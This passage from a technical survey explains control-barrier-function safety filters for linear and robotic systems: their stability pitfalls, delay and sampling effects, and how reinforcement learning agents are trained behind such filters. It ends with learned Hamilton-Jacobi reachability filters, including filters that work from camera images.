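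A filter's effect on stability can depend on operating conditions. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) models a test car whose filter limits sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, to 2° on one side. Below 12.9 metres per second (46 km/h), the car returns to straight driving from any state. At 30 metres per second, a car with no sideslip recovers only if it is initially turning at between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Otherwise the sideslip stays within its limit, but the filter steers harder and harder and the car spins faster and faster. Without the filter, the car is stable at both speeds. The model is linear, so it has no limit on steering or tyre grip, and a real car would reach those limits early in such a spin.

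*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) shows that, for linear systems of any size with one linear constraint, some trajectories grow without bound if the system has a positive real eigenvalue while the filter is active. If the number of positive real eigenvalues is odd, there is also an unwanted equilibrium. With a single input, neither result depends on the nominal controller or the filter's gains, so retuning them can't remove either problem.

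Retuning can still change how many starting states recover. Kiss and colleagues' simplest equations describe a mass on a spring with position q and velocity v, under the constraint v ≥ q/2 − 1. Without damping or a filter, the mass oscillates and stays safe as long as the amplitude is below 0.89. A low gain is usually the cautious choice for a filter, but here it makes the behaviour worse. With a gain of 0.3, the filter starts to intervene at an amplitude of 0.26, and the force it applies adds energy. An oscillation of amplitude 0.5, which was safe without the filter, now grows until q passes 2. Beyond that point the constraint requires a positive velocity, so the mass has to keep moving away. With a gain above 0.5, the filter removes energy while it is active.

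### When both modes are stable

A filtered linear system switches between two modes, one with the filter inactive and one with it active. In two dimensions, Kiss and colleagues prove that if both modes are stable, the system returns to its target from every state, whatever the gain. This is not true in three dimensions. In one of their examples, disturbances die out quickly in each mode on its own, and the target is the only equilibrium. But every trajectory they computed from outside a narrow region around the target ended in a lasting oscillation, sustained by the switching.

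One way to rule this out is to find a common Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that decreases in both modes. The 2026 paper on linear systems shows that a quadratic one exists exactly when both modes are stable and the product of their matrices has no negative real eigenvalues.

Even a stable filtered system may tolerate very little error. Mousavi and colleagues measure this tolerance with the margins engineers use for ordinary control loops. These margins are how much the filter's correction can be scaled up, shifted in phase or delayed before the active mode becomes unstable.

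| Example | Largest scaling | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state system | 1.294 | 33.8° | 1.50 s |
| Two-state system, redesigned | 6.155 | 90.8° | 1.18 s |
| Aircraft with a roll-rate limit | 1.018 | 2.88° | 1.09 s |

Without the filter, the aircraft's phase margin is about 73°. With it, the aircraft's actuators would have to deliver at least 100% of the filter's correction to satisfy the barrier condition, but no more than 101.8% to keep the active mode stable.

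A stable active mode does not always make the whole system stable, as the three-dimensional oscillation shows, although the paper claims that it does. The claim is true for systems with two states, so the margins for the two-state system are unaffected. The aircraft model has four states, but the paper also finds a common Lyapunov function for it for scalings from 0.1 to 1.015, and that result is still valid.

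### Changing the controller or the constraint

The same paper redesigns the nominal controller to increase the margins. The aircraft's largest scaling rises from 1.018 to 16.58. In the two-state system, however, the redesign reduces the delay margin. The new controller also corrects disturbances less strongly, so they die out about 2.5 times more slowly when the filter is inactive.

Another option is to design a nominal controller that never needs the filter. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) gives a formula for one. It applies when the input affects the constrained quantity only through its highest possible derivative, which leaves no hidden states. In the paper's example of two masses joined by a flexible link, the new controller restores safety and stability where switching had caused instability.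 However, the designer can no longer keep the original controller, which is the main convenience of a separate filter.

The designer can also choose a safe set that the system never leaves under the nominal controller, such as the set of states where a Lyapunov function for the nominal system is below some value. The filter then stays inactive and creates no unwanted equilibria, but the safe set may be much smaller than the constraint requires.

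If the system has hidden states, a second input can help. In the example with p, v and z, an input that acts directly on z lets the filter both keep p non-negative and stabilise z. *When are safety filters safe?* applies the same idea to a cart balancing a pole that must stay within 60° of upright. The ordinary filter keeps the pole within this limit by changing the force on the cart, which then drifts away. Adding a stability condition for the cart stops the drift, and the pole still reaches its target angle. If the safety and stability conditions conflict, filters usually relax the stability condition, and the cart could then drift again.

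When the system has only one input, the remedy works only if the barrier condition responds quickly compared with the hidden states. In a version of the cart with drag, a specially designed controller kept the cart from drifting when the barrier's decay rate was 10, but not when it was 2.

### Sampling and delay

High gains can also make a system overshoot its limit when the controller is digital, because the controller holds each input until the next update. The room in the continuous-time example could overshoot in this way with γ = 2 and hourly updates.

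With hourly updates, γ can be at most 1.05 per hour if the room is to stay within the 23 °C limit. Let h be the distance to the limit at an update. At the highest input the filter allows, the temperature starts to rise at a rate of γh. The rise slows as the room loses more heat and totals 0.952γh after an hour, which must be at most h. With updates every half hour, γ can be about twice as large. A slow computer therefore limits γ, even where a larger γ would help to stabilise hidden states.

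The discrete-time clipping filter avoids this problem because its model already describes an input held for a whole step. But it assumes that the input takes effect immediately. Suppose that in the example with the target at 2, each command takes effect one step late. Starting from 0 with no earlier command, the system moves as follows:

0, 0, 0.91, 1.82, 1.82, 0.71, −0.40, −0.20, 1.04, 2.11, …

The filter receives a reading of 0 twice and allows a push of 0.91 each time, and both pushes reach the system. The state peaks at 2.11 and next at 2.40, and it later drops below −1 as well.

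The filter can correct for a known delay by using its model to predict the state when the command takes effect. The prediction also depends on a and b, so the filter needs a wider margin. An unknown delay is harder to handle. The delay margins in the table bound the delay that the active mode can tolerate before it becomes unstable, but they don't guarantee safety. Mousavi and colleagues note that delays have no simple safety test like the one for scaling.

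### Abrupt inputs

With several states, the filter's output can change much more abruptly than in the scalar case. *Ensuring Safe and Smooth Control in Safety-Critical Systems* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that can steer but not change speed. The barrier condition divides by a number that approaches zero as the vehicle turns to face the centre of a round obstacle.

Suppose the vehicle travels at 1 metre per second, is 3 metres from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1 metre, and both barrier gains are 1. If it is heading 10° to one side of the centre, the filter requires it to turn away at 1.7 radians per second or more. At 1°, the minimum rises to 19 radians per second, or three turns a second. At 1° to the other side, the vehicle must turn just as fast in the opposite direction, so a small error in the measured heading can reverse the steering. Such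 rapid changes wear out actuators and undermine the guarantee, which assumes that the input doesn't change arbitrarily fast.

Liu and colleagues build smoothing into the model. Smoothing the filter's output afterwards would be unsafe, because the smoothed input would lag behind the safe one. In their model, the applied input is an extra state that follows a new command with a time constant τ. The filter chooses the command so that the smoothed input satisfies the barrier condition and the actuator limits, and it still solves one quadratic program per step.

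A larger τ makes the inputs smoother but slows the response, so the filter has to start correcting earlier. The guarantee assumes that some command always satisfies all the conditions at once. Smoothing the inputs makes this assumption harder to meet, because a vehicle that can't change its steering quickly has fewer ways to avoid an obstacle.

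## Training a reinforcement learning agent behind a filter

A controller designed without regard to the filter can stop short of its target, get stuck or oscillate. A controller that learns by trial and error can train with the filter in place and adapt to it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to raise the return, the total reward over a run. The policy is usually a neural network. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates the return after a given action, and adjust the policy to raise this estimate. For the room, the reward could be a negative number that combines the electricity bill with a penalty for discomfort. These agents rarely have regret bounds like those for the scalar learners, but they can control systems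 as complex as a walking robot.

### Adding the filter during or after training

The simplest option is to train the agent in a simulator without a filter and add the filter when the agent takes over the real system. The agent then controls a system that behaves differently from the one it trained on. Suppose it has learned to warm the room to 22.8 °C while electricity is cheap, so it can switch the heating off when the price rises. In calm conditions, the filter for the installer's box stops the room at 22.34 °C, and the stored heat runs out early. An agent that trains behind the filter can learn to depend less on preheating.

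Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared agents trained with and without a safety filter on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so an agent that followed the path exactly would violate them. In the final tests, every agent flew behind a predictive safety filter. The agents that had also trained behind it were penalized for each correction and started each training flight in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The highest possible return was 250.

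| Training | Return in tests | Training steps that broke a limit | Roughness of the inputs | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 83% | 16.4 | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, small penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 67% | 4.7 | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 1 | 214 | 0.22% | 7.5 | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 10 | 211 | 0.22% | 3.8 | 13.5 ms |

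Training behind the filter raised the return by 7% over plain training, but by only about 2% over training with a small penalty for breaking limits. The returns typically varied by about 14 points, so the 2% difference means little. The filter had a much larger effect on safety during training, leaving only a few violations. These occurred because the designers had softened the filter's constraints so that it always had a solution.

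Plain training also needed 2.5 times as many steps as the filtered agent to pass a return of 200. But each filtered step took about five times as long, so filtered training needed roughly twice the computing time. Filtering takes a smaller share of the time when the simulator is slow. In a more detailed simulation of the same drone, it added only two milliseconds to a 14-millisecond step.

### The zero-gradient problem

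At 22 °C, the filter allows at most 0.83 kilowatts of heating, so the room gets 0.83 kilowatts whether the agent proposes 0.9, 1 or 2. The derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed action is therefore 0 outside the admissible interval and 1 inside it, where the filter leaves the proposal unchanged.

Gradient-based training multiplies the effect of the executed action on the return by this derivative. When the proposed action is outside the interval, the product is zero, so the policy gets no signal to change its action at that state, even if the best action would be to switch the heating off.

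With several inputs, the gradient vanishes only along the blocked direction. When a proposal violates a single constraint nᵀu ≤ r, the derivative of the projection is the matrix

I − n nᵀ/‖n‖².

This matrix removes the part of a gradient along n, so the agent can learn to move along the edge of the safe region but not away from it. At a corner with as many independent active constraints as inputs, the gradient can become zero.

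In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call the cause "action aliasing", which means that many proposed actions lead to the same executed action, and therefore to the same reward and next state.

Random exploration helps if the agent's proposals are close to the interval. Suppose the agent proposes 1 kilowatt on average and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 kilowatts. About 29% of its proposals then fall below 0.83 kilowatts, which lets the agent observe the effect of less heating. If the average proposal has drifted to 2 kilowatts, only about one in 20,000 falls below 0.83 kilowatts.

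### Treating the filter as part of the environment

One way to train the agent is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and treat the filter as part of the system the agent controls. The critic then estimates the return for each action the agent proposes, safe or unsafe, and training does not require differentiating the filter.

This does not remove the underlying problem, because a perfect critic would assign the same value to all proposals that the filter clips to the same action. In practice the critic is an approximation, and its values often vary somewhat across those proposals. Markgraf and colleagues note that learning may therefore work better with an imperfect critic than with a perfect one.

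The designer also has to choose whether to store the proposed action or the executed one in the training data. An on-policy algorithm should store the proposal, because it learns only from its current policy's behaviour and its updates depend on how likely the policy was to propose each action. An off-policy algorithm can learn from any controller's data, so it can store either action. If it stores the executed action, the critic learns the value of safe actions but gets no data about unsafe proposals.

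In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested these choices on a simulated quadrotor. Storing the executed action seemed to help when the filter projected unsafe proposals, but it lowered performance when the filter replaced them with a random safe action. With both kinds of filter, the best results came from storing the proposal and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened.

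### Penalising interventions

A common penalty is w‖u − u_safe‖², where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the executed action and w is a weight. With w = 1 in the room at 22 °C, the penalty is 0.03 for a proposal of 1 kilowatt and 1.36 for a proposal of 2 kilowatts. The penalty gives the critic's value estimate a slope outside the interval, which training can use to move the policy's proposals back toward it.

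However, the penalty changes the agent's objective. Markgraf and colleagues tested penalty weights from 0.1 to 2 on four tasks. One was to run a heat pump and a battery in a building at low cost while keeping the indoor temperature near its target. On this task, an agent trained with the TD3 algorithm and no penalty triggered 17 interventions per run and had a return of −16.1. With a weight of 1, the agent learned to avoid interventions entirely, but its return fell to −23.1.

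Agents trained with another algorithm, A2C, were very sensitive to the penalty weight. On a pendulum-balancing task, the return was −177 without a penalty, −25 with a weight of 0.5 and −156 with a weight of 2. In a navigation task with an obstacle between the start and the goal, a weight of 1 lowered the return from −19 to −50 and raised interventions from 57 to 100 per run.

Penalties tend to work best when good performance already keeps the system away from its limits, as in balancing. In the navigation task, the shortest safe route passes close to the obstacles, so the best action is often on the edge of the safe region.

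### Differentiating through the projection

The filter can also be the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and the training algorithm uses the derivative of the projection to adjust the proposed action.

In the earlier example of two heaters that share 1 kilowatt, the filter projects the proposal (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). Here n is (1, 1), and the derivative of the projection is the matrix

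[0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5].

Suppose the critic estimates that each extra kilowatt raises the return by 3 if it comes from the first heater and by 1 if it comes from the second. Multiplying (3, 1) by the matrix gives (1, −1). A step of size 0.1 changes the proposal to (1.1, 0.9), and the filter then outputs (0.6, 0.4), so the agent has correctly shifted power to the more valuable heater.

Now suppose less heating would be better, and the critic's slopes are −1 and −1. Multiplying (−1, −1) by the matrix gives (0, 0), so the proposal stays at (1, 1) and the heaters keep running at (0.5, 0.5).

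An extra loss equal to the squared distance between the proposal and its projection pulls the proposal back toward the safe region. At (1, 1) its gradient is (1, 1), so a step of size 0.1 moves the proposal to (0.9, 0.9). The gradient shrinks as the proposal nears the limit, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The proposal therefore approaches (0.5, 0.5) without crossing into the safe region, where the ordinary gradient would take over.

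Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that estimates all the penalties that follow a proposal. Heating now can bring the rooms closer to their limits and cause more interventions later, so this critic can still estimate lower penalties for less heating when the proposal has reached the edge.

The table shows their results for TD3, whose policy gives one action for each state. Each entry is the average return, with the number of interventions per run in brackets. Returns closer to zero are better.

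| Task | Filter in the environment | The same, with a reward penalty | Differentiated filter | The same, with an extra loss or second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −10.5 (4) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −12.6 (12) |

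Without a remedy, differentiating through the filter gave clearly worse results on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. With a remedy, it gave the best average return on three tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the methods with penalties, because the table shows only the result for the best of four weights for each method, and the last column also shows only the better of two remedies. Differentiating through the filter also made training 3 to 12 times slower.

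Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C, which has a stochastic policy and a critic that takes only the state as input, makes identical updates whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy.

*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) avoids differentiating the filter. It attributes the zero-gradient problem to the tight link between the policy update and the projection, and separates them with the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method. The algorithm takes a small step from the executed action toward the safe action with the highest value predicted by the critic's slope, then trains the policy to output the result. In the room at 22 °C, suppose the equipment can supply or remove up to 2 kilowatts and the critic predicts a higher value for less heating. A 10% step from the executed action of 0.83 kilowatts toward −2 gives a target of 0.55 kilowatts, which is inside the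 safe interval. According to *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023), the method reduces to a standard algorithm when the actions have no constraints.

### Rescaling the agent's output

With a single input, the designer can avoid clipping altogether. The agent outputs a number v between −1 and 1, and the program converts it to

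u = midpoint + half-width × v,

where the midpoint and half-width are those of the admissible interval at the current state. Every v gives an admissible input, and different values of v give different inputs. The derivative of u with respect to v is the half-width, which is zero only if the interval has shrunk to a point.

The next table shows the conversion for the room with 2-kilowatt equipment. All numbers except the temperatures are in kilowatts.

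| Temperature | Admissible interval | Midpoint | Half-width | Input for v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | −2 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 22 °C | −2 to 0.83 | −0.58 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 23 °C | −2 to −1.25 | −1.63 | 0.38 | −1.44 |

Rescaling also changes actions that were already safe, so it does not meet the definition of a safety filter. Suppose an existing controller requests 0.5 kilowatts at 22 °C, which is safe and a quarter of full power. If the program treats this request as v = 0.25, the equipment removes 0.23 kilowatts instead. Rescaling therefore suits only an agent trained with it. If the uncertainty set later shrinks and the interval widens, the same v produces a different input, and the agent may need retraining.

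Krasowski and colleagues also proposed this kind of rescaling for several inputs, but their version needs a separate range for each input. When a constraint links the inputs, as it does for the two heaters, separate ranges exclude some safe combinations.

### Projection, replacement and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters for reinforcement learning by how they handle unsafe actions. Projection picks the safe action nearest to the one the agent proposed. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not be close to the proposed one, such as a fallback controller's output or a random safe action. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and rescaling is a version of masking for continuous inputs.

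Suppose the heating has five settings, and the first row below gives the probability that the agent chooses each one at 22 °C. The +1 and +2 kilowatt settings are unsafe. The other rows show how often the equipment would use each setting under each method. The fallback here is full cooling.

| Method | −2 kW | −1 kW | 0 kW | +1 kW | +2 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
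| Projection | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement by the fallback | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement by a random safe setting | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Masking | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Projection changes the agent's action the least, but the agent then gathers most of its experience at the edge of the safe region. Random replacement spreads the experience more evenly. Masking keeps the relative probabilities of the safe settings and avoids aliasing, because the agent never proposes an unsafe setting. An algorithm that learns a value for each setting must also exclude the masked ones when it estimates future rewards, or its estimates will include rewards from actions the agent can't take.

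Masking requires knowing the whole set of safe actions at every step. With five settings, a program can check each one. With many continuous inputs, finding the set may take too long, so a single fallback action may be the only practical choice.

When an agent chooses among discrete actions, researchers often call the filter a shield. Krasowski and colleagues describe one that Alshiekh and co-authors published in 2018. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the valve never opens while the pump is on". A program turns the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, and works out in advance which actions are safe in each state. The agent ranks several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, it executes a random safe action instead. The advance computation grows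 exponentially with the number of states, so the method only suits small discrete problems.

In 2018, Dalal and co-authors proposed a safety layer that changes each proposed action to the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that this layer only tries to prevent violations at the next step. So it would not help the cart that is already moving too fast to stop before its limit. When they tried the method on their drone task, it did not converge.

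In 2019, Cheng and co-authors used control barrier functions to filter an agent's actions. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the method also trains a neural network to predict the filter's corrections. It adds the predicted correction to each action the agent proposes before the filter checks it. The corrected action is often already safe, so the filter has less to compute, but the safety guarantee still comes from the filter. The agents learned faster than unfiltered ones on a pendulum task and a car-following task.

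Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, replacement and masking on two tasks: balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. All the filters used the same robust control invariant set, and the comparison covered five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. The filtered agents never broke the limits, but the unfiltered agents kept breaking them even after their training had converged.

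On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average return and needed far fewer interventions than projection. When the agent was also penalized for interventions, both replacement and projection outperformed the average unfiltered agent. In both tasks, however, the target lies well inside the safe set, so a random safe action is rarely a bad one. Replacement may do worse where the best action is at the limit of what is safe, as in driving close to an obstacle.

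### The effect on the final return

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best return an agent can achieve behind an ideal filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A filter is ideal, in Hsu and colleagues' sense, if it blocks only actions that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The agent can therefore make the system execute any safe action, but no unsafe one. Many researchers have assumed instead that filtering during training limits what an agent can achieve. The paper also proves that an algorithm that would converge on the unfiltered system converges on the filtered one, under the same technical conditions.

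The theorem extends Hsu and colleagues' performance result to learning, provided that the filter stays in place after training and does not change over time. The second condition fails if the filter's uncertainty set shrinks during training, because the agent then faces a system that keeps changing.

A filter that guards against a whole uncertainty set blocks some actions that would be safe under the true parameters, so it is not ideal in this sense. But it leaves every admissible action unchanged, so the same argument applies to those actions. An agent trained behind the filter can reach the best return that the admissible actions allow, and the remaining loss in return comes from uncertainty about the system.

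Oh and colleagues tested their theory with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In one task, the car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it drove quickly along a circle inside a square wall. They could not compute the ideal filter because the car had at least 40 measurements, so they used approximations. The safer approximation simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and allowed the action only if the fallback stopped the car within 100 steps without a crash.

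With this filter, the car broke no limit in five training runs on each task. The filtered agent's final return matched the unfiltered agent's on the first task and was significantly higher on the second, where it also learned much faster. On the circle, a faster car collects more reward but is more likely to hit the wall, and the filter kept the agent from wasting time on crashes. The unfiltered agent's runs ended at the first violation, so it missed all later reward, and the difference may partly reflect the filtered agent's longer runs.

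*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a study of a drifting car, also found that filtering sped up learning and raised the average reward. Early in training, the filter made large changes to the planned path, yet the car still went so far off course that runs ended early. The changes became smaller as training went on.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect of training behind a filter by removing that part of the method. On a similar task of driving around a circle, agents that had adapted to the filter averaged a return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for agents that had not. On a simple system with a position and a velocity, the returns were −220.6 with adaptation and −230.5 without, and the best possible controller scored −219.4. Each figure comes from only a few training runs, and the driving results without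 adaptation varied widely.

The main test was a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk while keeping out of regions that represented people. The filter was a neural network, so it had no formal guarantee. The table gives results over 4,096 walks.

| Controller | Walks without a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter added after training, cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 |
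| Barrier filter added after training, moderate setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Agent trained behind a learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The agent trained behind the filter kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The moderate barrier filter kept nearly as much, even though it was added after training and is based on a much simpler model of the robot. Adapting the agent to the filter seems to matter less for a robot that only has to change its walking direction occasionally than it does on the circle.

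When the simulation also pushed the robot at the start of each run, the agent trained behind the filter stayed out of the regions in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the cautious barrier filter and 21.5% without a filter. The agent trained behind the filter had the lowest return of the three because it had learned to let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the protected region.

### Tests on real robots

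Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real drone, a palm-sized Crazyflie, around a figure of eight. The agents trained in simulation, and each then made five real flights behind the filter. Out of a possible 375, the average return was 264 for plain training, 312 for training with a penalty for breaking limits, and 316 for training behind the filter. As in the simulated flights, the penalty gave most of the improvement that came from training behind the filter.

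For the real drone, the designers set the uncertainty bound to 0.052, the mean error in the model's one-step predictions plus three standard deviations. The largest error they measured was 0.127, but they treated the largest errors as outliers. The filter's formal guarantee therefore did not cover the worst errors they had seen.

Zhang and colleagues ran their humanoid controller on a real Unitree G1 robot, with boxes marking the protected region. The robot recovered its balance after a light push. When pushed hard, it fell away from the boxes and landed on its legs and torso. They reported no success rates for the real robot.

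In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), the same type of robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter after training with one in simulation. During training, a barrier filter corrected the agent's actions, and the reward encouraged actions that needed no correction. The simulator ran many robots in parallel, so the filter used a closed-form projection instead of a solver. The projection formula comes from continuous-time theory, but Yang and colleagues prove that its error in a discrete-time simulation becomes negligible as the time steps get shorter.

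In all three projects, the agents learned in simulation and the robots then ran the finished policies. The tests show that the policies transfer to real machines, but not whether a filter can keep a real machine safe while an agent learns on it from scratch.

### Reliance on the filter

An agent trained behind a filter may never learn to act safely by itself. If it proposes full heating in a room at 23 °C, the filter substitutes cooling and nothing bad happens. Without a penalty for such proposals, the agent has little incentive to stop making them.

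Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their trained agents in simulation with and without the filter. The agents trained with correction penalties of weight 0.1 and 1 had returns of 213 and 214 with the filter, but only 11 and 31 without it. For weights of 10 and 100, removing the filter hardly changed the average return. All the agents broke limits without the filter, including those trained with the heaviest penalties.

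The agent trained without the filter also did worse when the filter was added. Its score fell from 222, which it reached partly by breaking the limits, to 200. Any agent is likely to do worse on a system that it did not train on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay in place, and that reliance on it is then not a problem.

This answer is reasonable as long as the filter works, but a filter can run out of admissible inputs, its uncertainty bound can be wrong, and its hardware can fail. An agent that relies heavily on the filter makes these failures more dangerous. Each correction leaves the executed input on the edge of the admissible set. Without a penalty, Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor triggered almost 200 interventions per run, so its input was on that edge most of the time. Interventions that happen this often also can't serve as a warning that something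 unusual is happening.

In some tasks, a moderate penalty reduces this exposure with little loss of return. In the drone simulation, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return only from 214 to 211 and raised the unfiltered return from 31 to 211. In the building task, even the smallest penalty lowered TD3's return, although it cut the filter's interventions from 17 per run to 3.

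Yang and colleagues aim to train an agent that no longer needs the filter. They argue that a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare for a filter and that its noisy sensors make the filter less reliable. Their robot shows that an agent can retain safe behaviour from training, but without the filter there is no guarantee that it will act safely in situations it has not practised.

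## Filters learned from data

The filters described so far start from equations with a few unknown numbers. Nobody can write such equations for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, because the bag bends, the sweets slide, and the robot observes them only through camera images. An image clearly shows whether sweets have spilled, but by then it is too late to act, so the filter has to recognise the earlier moment when a spill becomes unavoidable.

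Engineers can train a neural network to filter a controller's actions by having it learn a quantity from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states that lead to failure whatever the controller does.

### The safety value function

The designer first chooses a margin ℓ(x), which is negative when the system has failed and zero or positive otherwise. For the cart that must not go past 10 metres, the margin can be 10 − p, where p is its position. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that occurs from state x onward under the best possible safety policy. If V(x) is negative, no policy can prevent a failure. The states where V is at least zero form the largest possible safe set.

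The value function satisfies a recursion:

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(x')},

where x' is the next state. The smallest margin occurs either now or later, and the input can only affect what happens later. If x' also depends on unknown parameters or a disturbance, the calculation uses the lowest V(x') over the uncertainty set for each input before choosing the best input.

Suppose the cart's speed can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 m/s and can change by at most 1 m/s per step. To compute V on a grid, a program sets V equal to the margin everywhere, then applies the recursion to every grid point repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass accounts for one more second of motion. At 5 metres and 3 m/s, the value starts at 5, falls to 2, then 0, then −1, and stays there. The table shows the final values.

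| Speed | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m | 7 m | 8 m | 9 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 m/s | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 m/s | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 m/s | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

Suppose the cart is at 3 metres, moving at 2 m/s, and the controller proposes to speed up to 3 m/s. The next state would be 5 metres at 3 m/s, which has a value of −1, so the filter intervenes. A switching filter picks the input with the highest next value, which is full braking. A filter that makes the smallest change holds the speed at 2 m/s, because the next value is then 2.

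If the brakes might deliver only half the commanded force, the cart may need an extra 4.5 metres to stop, so every value in the bottom row falls by 4.5.

Most learned filters switch between leaving the proposed action unchanged and overriding it. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a study of a robot hand, also describes a smoother alternative, in which a constant sets how strongly the filter adjusts the proposed action as the system nears the edge of the safe set.

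### Checking the bound in flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, computed the value function on a grid for a drone that was learning to fly up and down. The state was the drone's altitude and vertical speed, and the drone had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. They represented everything the model left out as an unknown acceleration that could differ from state to state, and they assumed the worst acceleration within a bound when computing the value function.

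The first bound on the unknown acceleration was a cautious guess of 1.5 m/s² in either direction. A Gaussian process then used flight data to estimate this acceleration at each state, and its 95% confidence interval became the new bound. Computing a new safe set took about two seconds.

Between updates, the system used new measurements to calculate the probability that the acceleration at the current state still lay within the bound. If this probability fell too low, the safety policy took over.

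In the first experiment, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so the drone dropped. The filter commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about a minute, the drone was roughly following its intended path. In the second experiment, the bound computed from the first ten seconds of data was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. The check detected this and kept the drone away from the floor until 20 seconds of data had produced a better bound.

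In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but stayed out of the airflow near the floor when the check was on.

The drone can stay safe even if the bound is wrong at some states. If the bound holds at every state where V equals some non-negative number, the safety policy can stop the drone from crossing that contour. Ideally, the filter would compute the probability that the bound holds along a whole contour. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so in flight the filter checked only the current state. The resulting guarantee gives only the probability that the safety policy can keep V from falling at that moment.

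### When the grid becomes too large

A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the drone's two variables and a trillion for six variables. A typical compressed description of a camera image in this research has 544 numbers, and a grid with only two points for each number would have more than 10^163 points.

A neural network can approximate V without a grid. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that its output at each visited state moves closer to the right-hand side of the recursion. However, the recursion alone has more than one solution. A network that gave −100 for every state would satisfy it perfectly, as long as no margin was below −100. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) credits the usual remedy to a 2019 paper by Fisac and co-authors, which adds a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

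V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(x')}.

This equation has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. But discounting gives distant failures less weight. For the cart at 5 metres and 3 m/s, the true value is −1. With γ = 0.99 the discounted value is −0.90, but with γ = 0.8 it is +0.81, so a state from which the cart cannot stop in time looks safe. The network also makes errors. Designers therefore usually set the filter to intervene when the value falls below a small positive threshold instead of zero.

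In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) recommend reinforcement learning when engineers can run or simulate the system but have no equations for it. Engineers who have the equations can train a network to satisfy the continuous-time version of the recursion directly.

### Filters that work from camera images

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter for the bag of sweets that uses a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of the robot. The world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state for any action. A second network, trained on images people labelled as safe or failed, computes the margin. Reinforcement learning then finds the value function and the safety policy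 using only the world model's predictions, so this stage causes no further spills.

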